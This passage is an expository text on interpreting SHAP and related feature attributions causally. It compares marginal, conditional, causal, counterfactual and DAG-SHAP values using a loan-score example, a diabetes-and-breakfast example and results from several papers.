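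The *partial dependence* of a model on a feature is the model's average output when one sets that feature to some value for everybody and leaves the other features as they are. It is the same as the marginal value function with one known feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is identical to the *back-door adjustment*, which Pearl published in 1993 as a way to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data:

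E[ Y given do(X = x) ] = the average, over the population's values c, of E[ Y given X = x and C = c ]

Here Y is the real outcome, X is the feature of interest and C stands for the other features. If the model's output is close to the expected outcome for every combination of features, its partial dependence on X equals the effect of X in the world, provided that C meets two conditions:

- C contains no effects of X, direct or indirect.
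- C blocks every back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. C blocks a path if it includes a mediator or a common cause on that path. It also blocks a path that runs through a collider, as long as C includes neither the collider nor any of its effects.

In the loan example, savings meet both conditions. The model includes income, which is a common cause of savings and the score and is not an effect of savings. The model's rate of 5 points per unit of savings is therefore also the real effect. Income fails the first condition because it affects savings. The model gives 1 point per unit of income, but the real effect is 2.5 points.

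Suppose a consultant who does not know the bank's formula fits a linear model to past scores. With income as the only feature, she gets the correct effect for income, 2.5. With savings as the only feature, she gets the wrong effect for savings, 6.2, because customers with more savings also tend to earn more. With both features, she gets the correct effect for savings but misses the part of income's effect that goes through savings. So when one feature causes another, we cannot expect one model's attributions to show the total effect of each.

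Partial dependence is easiest to defend as a causal effect when the feature comes late in the causal order. Zhao and Hastie use data on 506 areas of Boston, where air pollution probably does not cause the other recorded features, such as the crime rate or the number of rooms. In their models, predicted house prices barely change with pollution until it reaches a certain level, then fall sharply. Zhao and Hastie still leave open whether pollution or a confounder missing from the data causes the fall.

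Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, require less causal knowledge but also promise less. They take yes/no features, switch one from no to yes while leaving the others alone, and average the change in the prediction. They prove that this average is nonzero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome if

- the data include all the relevant variables
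- no feature is an effect of the outcome
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly
- the data are *faithful* to the causal graph, so that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

The user does not need to know how the features affect one another, but the theorem only identifies which features are direct causes and does not give their total effects.

A good fit to the data does not guarantee these conditions. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on simulated car-insurance data. Both predicted a claim's cost category with 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six largest average changes all came from car damage or theft, which are true direct causes. In the random forest, accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, although it is not a direct cause. When several features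 carry the same information, models can use different ones and predict equally well.

Low accuracy is a warning sign, though. When Cheng and colleagues hid six direct causes that had no link to any recorded feature, accuracy fell to 63–68%, and the models identified only about 70% of the remaining direct causes.

### The safety deposit box as a proxy

A *proxy* is a feature that predicts an outcome because it is related to a real cause. The safety deposit box in Beckers's example is a proxy for savings. If a model relies on the box, a correct attribution may give the box a large positive score even though renting one has no effect on the outcome. Reading a proxy's score as an effect generally produces an error with the same sign as the proxy's association with the outcome.

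Running the model with a different input does not expose the error. If someone changes "no box" to "box" on the applicant's form, the model may well predict a loan, but if she takes out a box because of the attribution, the bank still refuses her. No past customer had both a box and her savings of 25,000, so the training data did not determine what the model should predict.

Cheng and colleagues would count the box as a success if the bank's records lacked savings. Their theorem would then let both income, a cause of savings, and the box, an effect of savings, stand in for the missing variable. This makes sense for checking whether a model relies on relevant information, but not for advising an applicant, because a higher income would help the applicant and a box would not.

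### Confounders and mediators in a renewal model

The SHAP package's documentation includes a warning against causal readings, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. They simulate 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They train a tree-based model on eight features but withhold how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer runs into.

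SHAP ranks the discount, ad spend and the number of bugs reported as the three most important features. Because the data are simulated, the true effects are available in the code.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Proxy for usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
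| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Customers who need the product get smaller discounts |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Another feature, interactions, takes most of the credit |
| Economy | Positive | About right | Unrelated to the other features |

Need for the product is an omitted confounder that biases the estimated effects of both discounts and bug reports on renewal. The direction of the bias depends on how need affects the feature and how it affects renewal. Greater need leads to smaller discounts and more renewals, so discounts look harmful. It also leads to more bug reports, so bug reports look helpful. The bias is large enough to reverse the sign for discounts because, under the coefficients in the code, need affects renewal much more than discounts do. If a customer has an even chance of renewing, one more unit of need directly raises the chance to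 78%, while going from no discount to the maximum of 50% raises it only to 54%.

Ad spend is different because the data include its confounders. Dillon and colleagues correct for them with *double machine learning*. They predict both ad spend and renewal from the other features, then check whether the unpredicted part of ad spend correlates with the unpredicted part of renewal. It does not (p = 0.85), which is correct. The same method still finds a large negative effect for discounts, because no recorded feature measures need well enough. To correct that estimate, the company would have to measure need or find some randomness in who gets a discount, for example from an experiment.

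Sales calls get too little credit because much of their effect passes through a mediator, customer interactions. In the renewal formula, a call has a direct weight of 0.005, and the interaction that comes with it has a weight of 0.015, so a model that includes both features gives most of the credit to interactions. The attribution is too small when the two parts of an effect have the same sign, as here, and it can have the wrong sign when they have opposite signs. Zhao and Hastie find an apparent case of the latter in the Boston data, where houses further from the centres of employment cost more overall, but greater distance lowers the price if the other features stay fixed. This may be because much of the benefit of living further out comes from things like less crime.

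Mediators can also make a reading wrong once someone acts on it. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances of survival. The prediction was accurate under that policy, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would remove the care that lowered their risk.

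Dillon and colleagues think that when in doubt, it is generally safer to control for a feature than to leave it out. Leaving out a confounder tends to produce spurious effects, whereas including a mediator tends to hide or split real effects. But this advice fails for colliders, because including one can also produce spurious effects.

### Why a large breakfast counts against diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with patients who eat breakfast before a blood test, against their doctor's instructions. Their equation for blood glucose is

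glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. (Martin and Haufe label these figures as variances, but their derivation uses the 10 as a standard deviation.) Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and both affect glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

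Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 135 and ate 90 units of carbohydrates. The probability of diabetes depends on what the doctor knows:

| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Breakfast | 15% |
| Glucose | 37% |
| Both | 1.6% |

The high reading on its own makes diabetes more likely. When the doctor learns about the breakfast, it explains the reading, and the probability drops. Breakfast contributes 0 if the doctor learns about it first and −35.4 percentage points if she learns about it second, so its conditional Shapley value is the average, −17.7 points. Glucose gets +4.3 points. Someone who took breakfast's value as an effect would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

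Marginal values do not solve this. The best possible prediction model for these data is

P(diabetes) = σ( 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109) )

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Carbohydrates have a negative weight in the model itself, so unusually large breakfasts get negative marginal values too.

The loan data have the same structure. To predict a customer's initial deposit, one could calculate savings − 0.3 × income. Income has a negative weight in this formula, although income and deposits are unrelated across all customers.

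Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a *suppressor*, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature. Definitions vary, and Martin and Haufe include any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider, even if the feature is informative on its own. *Collider bias* is the false association that comes from conditioning on a collider or one of its effects.

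The breakfast example violates Cheng and colleagues' condition that no feature be an effect of the outcome, since diabetes raises glucose. But colliders can also distort attributions when that condition holds, for example if the collider is an effect of a hidden cause of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing credited features that are independent of the outcome. This would remove breakfast, but it would not detect a real cause whose score has the wrong sign.

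Martin and Haufe construct such a case with body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar as features. In their simulation, a higher BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes affect the two blood measures. A high BMI nevertheless gets negative Shapley values because the two measures are colliders.

### Intervening on the other features

One way to avoid collider bias is to look at each feature on its own. Breakfast alone does not change the probability of diabetes, so it gets zero. The drawback is that some features matter only in combination. If two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product, neither feature says anything about the outcome by itself, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe give this example with values of 0 and 1, for which it does not work.)

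Their alternative, *cc-Shapley* (short for "causal context Shapley"), keeps the combinations but treats the other features differently. The contribution of feature X_j in the context of a set S of other features is

E[ Y given X_j and do(S) ] − E[ Y given do(S) ]

We observe X_j but set the context features by intervention, then average over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. The intervention removes the arrows into the context features, so it cannot create an association between two of their causes.

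In the example, setting the patient's glucose to 135, perhaps with an infusion, makes the reading independent of breakfast and diabetes. Learning about the breakfast then leaves the probability at 15%, so breakfast gets a value of zero. Glucose keeps its 4.3 points because nothing in the causal model affects breakfast, so setting breakfast gives the same result as observing it. The values now sum to +4.3, even though the prediction for this patient is 13.4 points below average. Martin and Haufe accept this mismatch, although one of the three properties Lundberg and Lee required was that the values sum to the prediction's difference from the average.

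The cc-Shapley method does not intervene on X_j itself because then no feature in the example would get any credit, since neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes. So cc-Shapley values are not effects either. Glucose gets a positive value, yet lowering a patient's glucose does not change whether the patient has diabetes. The safety deposit box would also still get credit, because having a box is evidence of high savings. The method removes collider bias but not errors from proxies and omitted confounders.

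To compute the values, one takes a structural causal model, replaces the equations for the context features with random draws, and simulates data from the altered model. One then trains two prediction models on the data, one with X_j and one without. This requires the causal graph, and the number of contexts doubles with every additional feature.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features each. They measured how the weight of one feature changed when they added a second. When the second feature was mostly a collider, observing it often moved the weight far from its original value, but intervening on it left the weight about the same. An algorithm inferred the graphs from the data, which was possible partly because the simulated noise was not normally distributed. In the BMI example, cc-Shapley correctly gives high values of BMI a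 positive score.

The only real data are measurements of eight proteins in cells, with the protein PKA as the target. Another protein, PKC, has a slightly positive association with PKA on its own but gets mixed or negative Shapley values. Its cc-Shapley values stay slightly positive. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that the cc-Shapley values are right. Martin and Haufe compare them with single-feature associations, which they themselves consider insufficient, and evaluate them on data simulated from a causal model fitted to the measurements.

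### Whether a suppressor deserves its score

Ordinary attributions have a good defence against this criticism. The prediction model does use breakfast, and should. Without it, the patient would have a predicted risk of 37% instead of 1.6%. A negative score is correct because the breakfast lowered this prediction. Beckers's view that attribution is appropriate for explaining a model's own behaviour supports this defence, as does the argument by Janzing and colleagues that an attribution should describe the program.

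cc-Shapley could mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model does. She might take a score of zero to mean that she can safely delete the breakfast field, but the patient's prediction would then be badly wrong. Martin and Haufe define their values with the actual outcome instead of a particular model's output, and say that they want to ignore properties of specific models. Their method therefore analyzes the data, although they present it as a correction to explainable AI.

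Still, the reply only works if the reader knows that the score describes the model. Martin and Haufe's criticism also covers people who use attributions for scientific discovery, and learning that breakfast lowers a model's predictions doesn't help a researcher looking for causes of diabetes. Even an engineer may misjudge the model if she takes the negative score to mean that it has learned something absurd about food. Both need the causal graph to tell a useful suppressor from a real protective factor.

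### Evidence on causal misreading

Researchers can only measure how well attributions recover effects if they know the effects, so most tests use simulations. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes an attribution method that follows causal paths and tests it on randomly generated causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. The test checks whether attributions rank the features in the same order as their effects on each individual. In the main comparison, the new method receives the true causal equations, so errors in the equations don't affect its results, but someone explaining a real decision would have to deal with errors in both the equations and the attributions.

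Researchers can measure effects inside a neural network directly by changing the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out patterns in a network's internal activity. It compares the size of each feature's SHAP value with the size of the change that followed an intervention on the feature. After controlling for how active the features were, the rank correlation was 0.184 with a linear classifier and 0.150 with a small neural network, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Confounders in the outside world cannot explain these weak correlations, because the interventions take place inside a computer.

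Causal readings are common in published research. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that some applied papers claim a one-unit increase in a feature would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. For the loan applicant's savings, this claim implies a change of 10,000 points for each additional unit of money, when the actual change is 5 points.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input. It found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One paper treated SHAP values as evidence of what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. The 42% also includes papers that only described associations, so the share that made causal claims about the data is smaller.

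Ragodos and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true relationship was linear. Both methods often got even the sign of a feature's association wrong, including when the features were independent and the model predicted well. For SHAP, they trace this to the comparison with the average, which also explains the negative value for the customer with savings of 21,000. Dividing each value by the feature's distance from its mean helped but did not solve the problem. They recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and testing these separately. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly regards attributions based on associations as hints at best. This advice is reasonable, but the hints can be poor. In the renewal example, two of SHAP's three most important features had no effect.

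User studies suggest that better attributions would not be enough to prevent misreadings. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that resembled attributions. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The study shows how hard such explanations are to understand even when the question is only about the model, though it did not test causal readings.

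*Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies a situation closer to the applicant's. Participants often understood correctly which features had contributed most to a decision. But four of them also inferred from the sign and size of a contribution which way to change the feature, which the scores do not show. Curves that plot the prediction against a feature do show this for one applicant, but participants assumed the same curve would hold for other applicants.

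## Putting a causal graph into the Shapley value

Suppose the person explaining the refusal knows that income affects savings and not the reverse. Neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values can use this knowledge. Marginal values ignore the link between the two features, and conditional values would be the same if the arrow pointed the other way. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put the knowledge into the value function:

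v(S) = E[ f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) ]

The value of a feature set S is the model's average output when we set the features in S to the applicant's values in the world and let the remaining features respond as the causal graph implies. Janzing and colleagues started from the same expression, but they intervened on the fields of the application form instead, which reduced it to the marginal version.

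### The loan score with the arrow included

The average score is −50,000 with nothing set and −25,000 with both features set, as in the other versions. Setting only income also changes savings, so the average score is −12,500, as in the conditional version. Income doesn't change when only savings are set, so the average is −40,000, as in the marginal version.

| Order | Income adds | Savings add |
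|---|---|---|
| Income first | 37,500 | −12,500 |
| Savings first | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | 26,250 | −1,250 |

Heskes and colleagues split each step into a direct and an indirect effect. The *direct effect* is the change in the expected output when the feature takes the applicant's value while the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The *indirect effect* is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result. Setting income first adds 15,000 directly, because her income is 15,000 above the mean. It adds another 22,500 indirectly, because average savings rise by 4,500 and each unit adds 5 points. If savings come first, their value is already fixed, so income adds only the direct 15,000. Averaged over the two orders, income's 26,250 consists of 15,000 direct and 11,250 indirect. Savings affect no other feature, so their −1,250 is all direct.

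Savings get a negative value for the same reason as in the conditional version. They are above the average for all customers but 2,500 below what one would expect at her income, which lowers her score by 12,500 points. The shortfall comes from her initial deposit, which was 2,500 when the average is 5,000. Saving more would still raise her score, by 5 points for each extra unit.

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige had earlier proposed *asymmetric* Shapley values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the loan example, only the first row of the table counts, so income gets 37,500 and savings get −12,500. Income receives everything that follows from earning 75,000, and savings receive only the part that income does not account for.

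The initial deposit shows how the arrows affect the values. If the bank adds a deposit field but doesn't use it, the deposit's marginal value is 0 and its conditional value is −4,150. Averaged over all six orders, the causal values are 26,250 for income, 5,000 for savings and −6,250 for the deposit. The deposit gets credit because it affects savings, and it would get none if savings affected the deposit instead. Adding the deposit leaves income's causal value unchanged but lowers its conditional value from 25,050 to 20,850. The causal value for savings does change, so causal values also depend partly on which features are listed.

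### The same data under four graphs

Heskes and colleagues compare the versions on a model that uses only the second of two features, f = βx₂. Both features average zero, and among people with X₁ = x₁ the average of X₂ is αx₁. Four graphs could produce this correlation:

- Chain: X₁ affects X₂. For example, the season affects the temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals from the temperature.
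- Fork: X₂ affects X₁. Now X₂ is the season, X₁ is the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- Confounder: a hidden variable affects both, as a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea.
- Cycle: each affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may also do.

Whatever the graph and the version, the attributions follow one of three patterns.

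| Pattern | Credit for X₁ (all indirect) | Credit for X₂ (all direct) |
|---|---|---|
| D (direct only) | 0 | βx₂ |
| E (evenly split) | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| R (root cause) | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ |

Their co-author Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, lists which version produces which pattern:

| Version | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | D | D | D | D |
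| Conditional, symmetric | E | E | E | E |
| Conditional, asymmetric (Frye and colleagues) | R | D | E | E |
| Causal, symmetric | E | D | D | E |
| Causal, asymmetric | R | D | D | E |

Intervening on X₁ changes the prediction in the chain and the cycle, where X₂ responds to it, but not in the fork or the confounder. Only the two causal versions credit X₁ in the first two graphs and not in the others. Marginal values miss its effect in the chain and the cycle, while symmetric conditional values credit it in all four graphs. Frye and colleagues' version correctly gives X₁ no credit in the fork, because X₂ has to come first there. It wrongly credits X₁ in the confounder, where neither feature comes before the other, because it averages over both orders and conditions on X₁ as if X₁ affected X₂.

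The loan example has the same ambiguity. The figures for income and savings fit all four graphs equally well, but the symmetric causal values differ:

| Assumed relation | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | 26,250 | −1,250 |
| Savings affect income | 13,800 | 11,200 |
| A hidden variable affects both | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Each affects the other | 25,050 | −50 |

The third row contains the marginal values and the fourth contains the conditional values. Heskes and colleagues prove that, in general, causal values equal marginal values when all the dependence between features comes from hidden common causes, and equal conditional values when it all comes from mutual influence.

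Most users cannot draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask only for an ordering of groups of features and, for each group, whether its members are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. From this, they can rewrite every interventional distribution as an ordinary conditional one and estimate it from data. This takes about as much computation as conditional values, which can be considerably more than marginal values require.

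Heskes and colleagues compared three kinds of Shapley values on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a tree-based model on a time trend, two variables for the season and four for the weather, and assumed that the season affects the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by the temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and symmetric causal values gave credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues consider the symmetric causal explanation the most natural, but they did not test this on users and call for studies that do.

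### Whether the average over orders means anything

Causal values can count an order in which savings come first, even though income affects savings, because every step in either order is the effect of an intervention that someone could in principle carry out. The 37,500 is the effect of setting everyone's income to 75,000 while savings respond, and the 15,000 is the effect of the same change after an intervention has fixed everyone's savings at 25,000. Causal values therefore escape Rozenfeld's objection that conditional values treat savings as a cause of income when savings come first.

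The average of the two steps is harder to defend. The applicant's income is 15,000 above the mean, so a causal value of 26,250 comes to 1.75 points per unit of income. The real effect is 2.5 points per unit if savings respond and 1 point if they don't, so using the causal Shapley value to predict the result of a pay rise would give the wrong answer in both cases.

The average can even hide an effect completely. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example for its own kind of Shapley value that also works here. Suppose the bank deducted 0.75 points per unit of income instead of adding 1. Each extra unit of income would lower the score by 0.75 points if savings stayed fixed and raise it by 0.75 if savings responded to income. Income's causal Shapley value would then be zero for everyone. Splitting the applicant's value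 would reveal a direct part of −11,250 and an indirect part of +11,250.

Heskes and colleagues defend the averaging on psychological grounds. On one theory, people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders. On another, they give most of the credit to the first event in a chain, which would favour asymmetric values. These theories may explain why a number feels natural to a reader, but the average still isn't the effect of any intervention. With only a few features, one can report the steps themselves instead of their average (37,500 if savings respond, 15,000 if they don't).

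Asymmetric values avoid averaging when the causal order is complete, but they have a different weakness. Heskes and colleagues illustrate it with the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is 1. Suppose the features are independent, each value is equally likely, and the output for some case is 1. The average output is 1/2, and it remains 1/2 when only one feature is known. The feature that comes second therefore gets the entire increase of 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4.

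Suppose we now add an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with a strength of zero. This doesn't change the data or the effects of any intervention, so the symmetric causal values remain 1/4 and 1/4. But the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, because X₁ must now come before X₂. The same change appeared in simulations with neural networks, each trained on 100 cases.

XOR is an extreme case, since neither feature has any influence without the other. In the bank's formula, the contributions of income and savings add up, so a zero-strength arrow would make no difference. The more a model's features interact, the more certain one should be of the arrows before dropping symmetry.

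### Explaining the prediction or the real outcome

Causal Shapley values explain f, the output of a prediction model. The same interventions can also explain Y, the outcome in the world:

v(S) = E[ Y given do(X_S = x_S) ]

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) call the resulting scores *do-Shapley values* in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. They set out axioms that a measure of causal contribution should satisfy, derive the values from them, and give a criterion for when the values can be estimated efficiently without an experiment. They use the example of a video streaming service that expects a loyal customer to leave and wants to know how much advertising, sales calls and discounts each contribute to that.

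Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values are identical for the bank's score, because the formula itself produces the score. They differ when a model predicts an outcome that something else produces. For example, a model trained on the bank's past decisions might rely on whether someone has a safety deposit box. Giving everyone a box would change the model's predictions, so the box has a nonzero causal Shapley value, but its do-Shapley value is zero because the bank's decisions would stay the same.

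Martin and Haufe make the same point with their example of breakfast and diabetes. The diabetes model's output is an effect of both its inputs, and breakfast enters it with a negative weight. For the patient with a glucose reading of 135 and a breakfast of 90, breakfast's causal Shapley value is about −27 percentage points, which is further from zero than its conditional value of −17.7. Diabetes itself responds to neither breakfast nor glucose, so both do-Shapley values are zero. That is right as a statement about the causes of diabetes, but it leaves nothing to explain why this patient's predicted risk is 13.4 points below average. (Their own method, cc-Shapley, keeps some credit for glucose because it intervenes only on the other features.)

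Papers use the names "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" inconsistently. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats them as two names for one value, while *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by whether f or Y appears in the value function. The distinction is worth keeping because the box would otherwise have two different scores called "causal".

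Explaining Y also requires more causal knowledge than explaining f. Both require knowing how the features affect each other. One can run the model to see how they affect its output, but explaining Y also requires knowing how they affect the outcome. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph in which the data determine v(S) for every set S, and it permits hidden confounders only if the data still determine these values. In Dillon and colleagues' subscription example, each customer's need for the product affected both discounts and renewals, but nobody recorded it. The data would therefore not determine the discount's do-Shapley value, but one could still compute its causal Shapley value for the renewal model. That value would explain how the model uses discounts, but it would not correct the bias caused by the missing information.

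A graph can also reduce the number of calculations by showing which sets of features must have the same value. For instance, once savings are fixed, also setting the deposit changes nothing, so one calculation covers the sets with and without the deposit.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

All these versions describe interventions on the whole population, even though the explanation is for one person. Lee and colleagues use the information about her case that Pearl's third level, imagining otherwise, makes available. Their *natural total effect* of a set of features is the person's actual outcome minus the outcome she would have had with the values of another, randomly chosen person for those features. Her background, such as her initial deposit, stays as it was. In symbols, with u for her background, u′ for the other person's and Z for the set of features,

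NTE(Z) = Y with Z as in u − Y with Z as in u′, both for the person with background u

averaged over all u′. If several backgrounds fit what is known about her, one averages over those too. A feature's contribution is the change in this effect when the feature joins the set, and averaging the contributions over all orders gives the *counterfactual Shapley value*.

For the applicant's score, the results are again 26,250 and −1,250, because the formula is linear. They differ from the causal values if one explains the yes-or-no decision instead:

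1. With her deposit of 2,500, she would need an income above 85,000 to get the loan. About 11% of customers earn that much, so with a random customer's income she would succeed 11% of the time.
2. With her own income, she would need savings above 30,000. About 24% of customers have them.
3. With both income and savings from the same random customer, she would succeed 22% of the time, which is the share of all customers who qualify.

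Given that she was refused, the natural total effects are −11 percentage points for income, −24 for savings and −22 for both together. Income's contribution is −11 if it comes first and about +2 if it comes second, which averages to −4. Savings' average contribution is −18.

The causal Shapley values for the same refusal are +7 for income and −29 for savings. Income counts in her favour here because setting everyone's income to 75,000 would raise the approval rate from 22% to 38%. But only people with a deposit above 7,500 would benefit, and hers was 2,500. The counterfactual value reflects the fact that an income of 75,000 was not enough for her.

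Lee and colleagues want an attribution method to have three properties:

- *Causal admissibility*: a feature scores zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome, whatever values the other features had, in any situation that fits the observations.
- *Explanatory power*: a feature gets a nonzero score whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- *Normality*: unusual causes count for more. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people name the lightning.

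They prove that counterfactual Shapley values have all three, except in rare cancellations like the one with the weight of −0.75. To catch those cases, they suggest reporting the variance of the contributions alongside their average.

Causal Shapley values fail the first test. In one example, 90% of people get the flu only if they have not had a flu shot, 1% get it either way and 9% never get it. One person in ten has the shot. Alice had the shot and still caught the flu, so she must be in the 1% who get it either way. Her shot's counterfactual value is therefore zero. Its causal value is 0.9 × (1% − 91%) = −81 percentage points, where 1% and 91% are the risks of flu with and without the shot. The paper's description codes flu as 0, but its numbers are correct only if flu is coded as 1. The causal value describes the vaccine well but does not help explain why Alice fell ill.

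Two image experiments compare the versions. The first used coloured handwritten digits whose hue correlated with the digit. The zeros were white, so changing the hue had no effect on them. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on the coloured images and another on grey versions. Conditional values were identical for the two classifiers, although only one could use colour. Causal values correctly gave hue no credit in the grey classifier, but they gave it credit for the coloured classifier's predictions on white zeros. Counterfactual values were ranges, which always included 0 for the white zeros.

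The second experiment compared two classifiers that detect whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling often opens the mouth, so one classifier was trained on data reweighted so that smiles and open mouths were unrelated. For a photo of a smiling man with his mouth closed, conditional and causal values assigned credit to the smile in both classifiers. The counterfactual value was positive for the standard classifier and indistinguishable from zero for the reweighted one. The signs of the counterfactual values also distinguished the two classifiers across a larger set of photos, with 20 for each combination of smiling or not smiling and open or closed mouth (p < 0.001).

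These results agree with the theory, but Lee and colleagues built the causal models behind both datasets and judged the attributions against their own expectations. The results don't show whether other people find the explanations better.

The main difficulty with counterfactual values is that even experiments may not determine them. Suppose an investor bets on a stock rising or falling, and each is equally likely. Either bet wins half the time, so the choice has no average effect. Yet if she bet on a rise and won, she would have lost by betting on a fall. If she had also tossed an unrelated coin beforehand, the coin would have had no average effect either, but she would have won whichever way it landed. Data on wins look the same for the bet and the coin, even though only the bet mattered, so the data can give only a range for the counterfactual value. Lee and colleagues prove that for yes/no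 variables, observational data without causal assumptions don't narrow the range at all.

### Giving credit to arrows

Sun and colleagues object to both ways of ordering features. If savings may come first, they get credit for what they inherited from income. If income must come first, it never gets credit for what it achieves in combination with savings. The proposed solution, *DAG-SHAP*, gives credit to arrows instead of features. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph of arrows without loops.)

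The loan example has three arrows: from income to savings, from income to the score and from savings to the score. Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that a feature passes along that arrow but not along its other arrows. For example, one could pass an income of 75,000 to savings while the bank's formula still used other customers' incomes. The intervention on the arrow into savings must come before the one on the arrow out of it, but the intervention on the arrow from income to the score can come at any point, so there are three valid orders. DAG-SHAP averages each arrow's contribution over these orders and gives each feature the sum for its outgoing arrows.

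For the applicant's score, the arrow from income to savings adds 22,500 in every order, the arrow from income to the score adds 15,000, and the arrow from savings to the score subtracts 12,500. Income therefore gets 37,500 and savings get −12,500, as they do with asymmetric values. The two methods can differ only if features interact.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the inheritance problem with a feature X₁ that is uniform between 0 and 1, and a second feature X₂ that equals X₁ plus another such random number. The output is the larger of the two features, which is always X₂. If X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, then X₁ and the added number are each 1/2 above their averages, and the output is 1 above its average. An equal split seems right, and DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each feature. Symmetric causal values are 1/4 for X₁ and 3/4 for X₂. (The published figures are 3/2 and 1/2 for DAG-SHAP, and 3/4 and 5/4 for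 the symmetric version. They measure the first step from an output of 0 but use averages over the random numbers in later steps.)

This supports their complaint about inherited credit. They also list the symmetric version as violating "causality" and call its interventions incoherent, because X₂ takes its value without the X₁ that helped produce it. This objection is less convincing, because every intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

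DAG-SHAP also has some of the weakness that XOR exposes, because an arrow with no effect still shifts the credit. Adding a zero-strength arrow from X₁ to X₂ changes their values from 1/4 each to 1/6 for X₁ and 1/3 for X₂, since the arrow from X₁ to the output comes last in only one of the three valid orders. The change is smaller than with asymmetric values.

DAG-SHAP's values were closest to the benchmark on all three datasets and for both types of model. On synthetic data with a neural network, its mean error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, 58.75 for symmetric causal values and 78.92 for asymmetric ones. Sun and colleagues made the benchmark by copying features so that each copy had a single outgoing arrow, then computing asymmetric causal values for the copies and adding them up. That is nearly the same as giving credit to arrows, so the benchmark favours DAG-SHAP by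 design. The low errors show that the approximation works, but they are not evidence that DAG-SHAP divides credit correctly.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also separates what a variable adds from what it inherits, but for a whole population. Sun and colleagues describe the method as dividing the uncertainty of an outcome among the independent parts of the variables. In the loan example, income accounts for 61% of the variance of the score and savings for the other 39%, which comes entirely from differences in initial deposits. The bank can use these figures to explain why its customers' scores differ, but not to explain the applicant's own score.

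### Choosing a version

The refusal shows how much the choice matters. Each row divides the same difference, from an average approval rate of 22% to the applicant's 0%, in rounded percentage points.

| Version | Income | Savings | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −22 | The model and data |
| Causal, symmetric | +7 | −29 | A rough causal ordering |
| Causal, asymmetric | +16 | −38 | An ordering one is sure of |
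| DAG-SHAP | +12 | −33 | The individual arrows |
| Counterfactual | −4 | −18 | The equations, or a willingness to accept a range |

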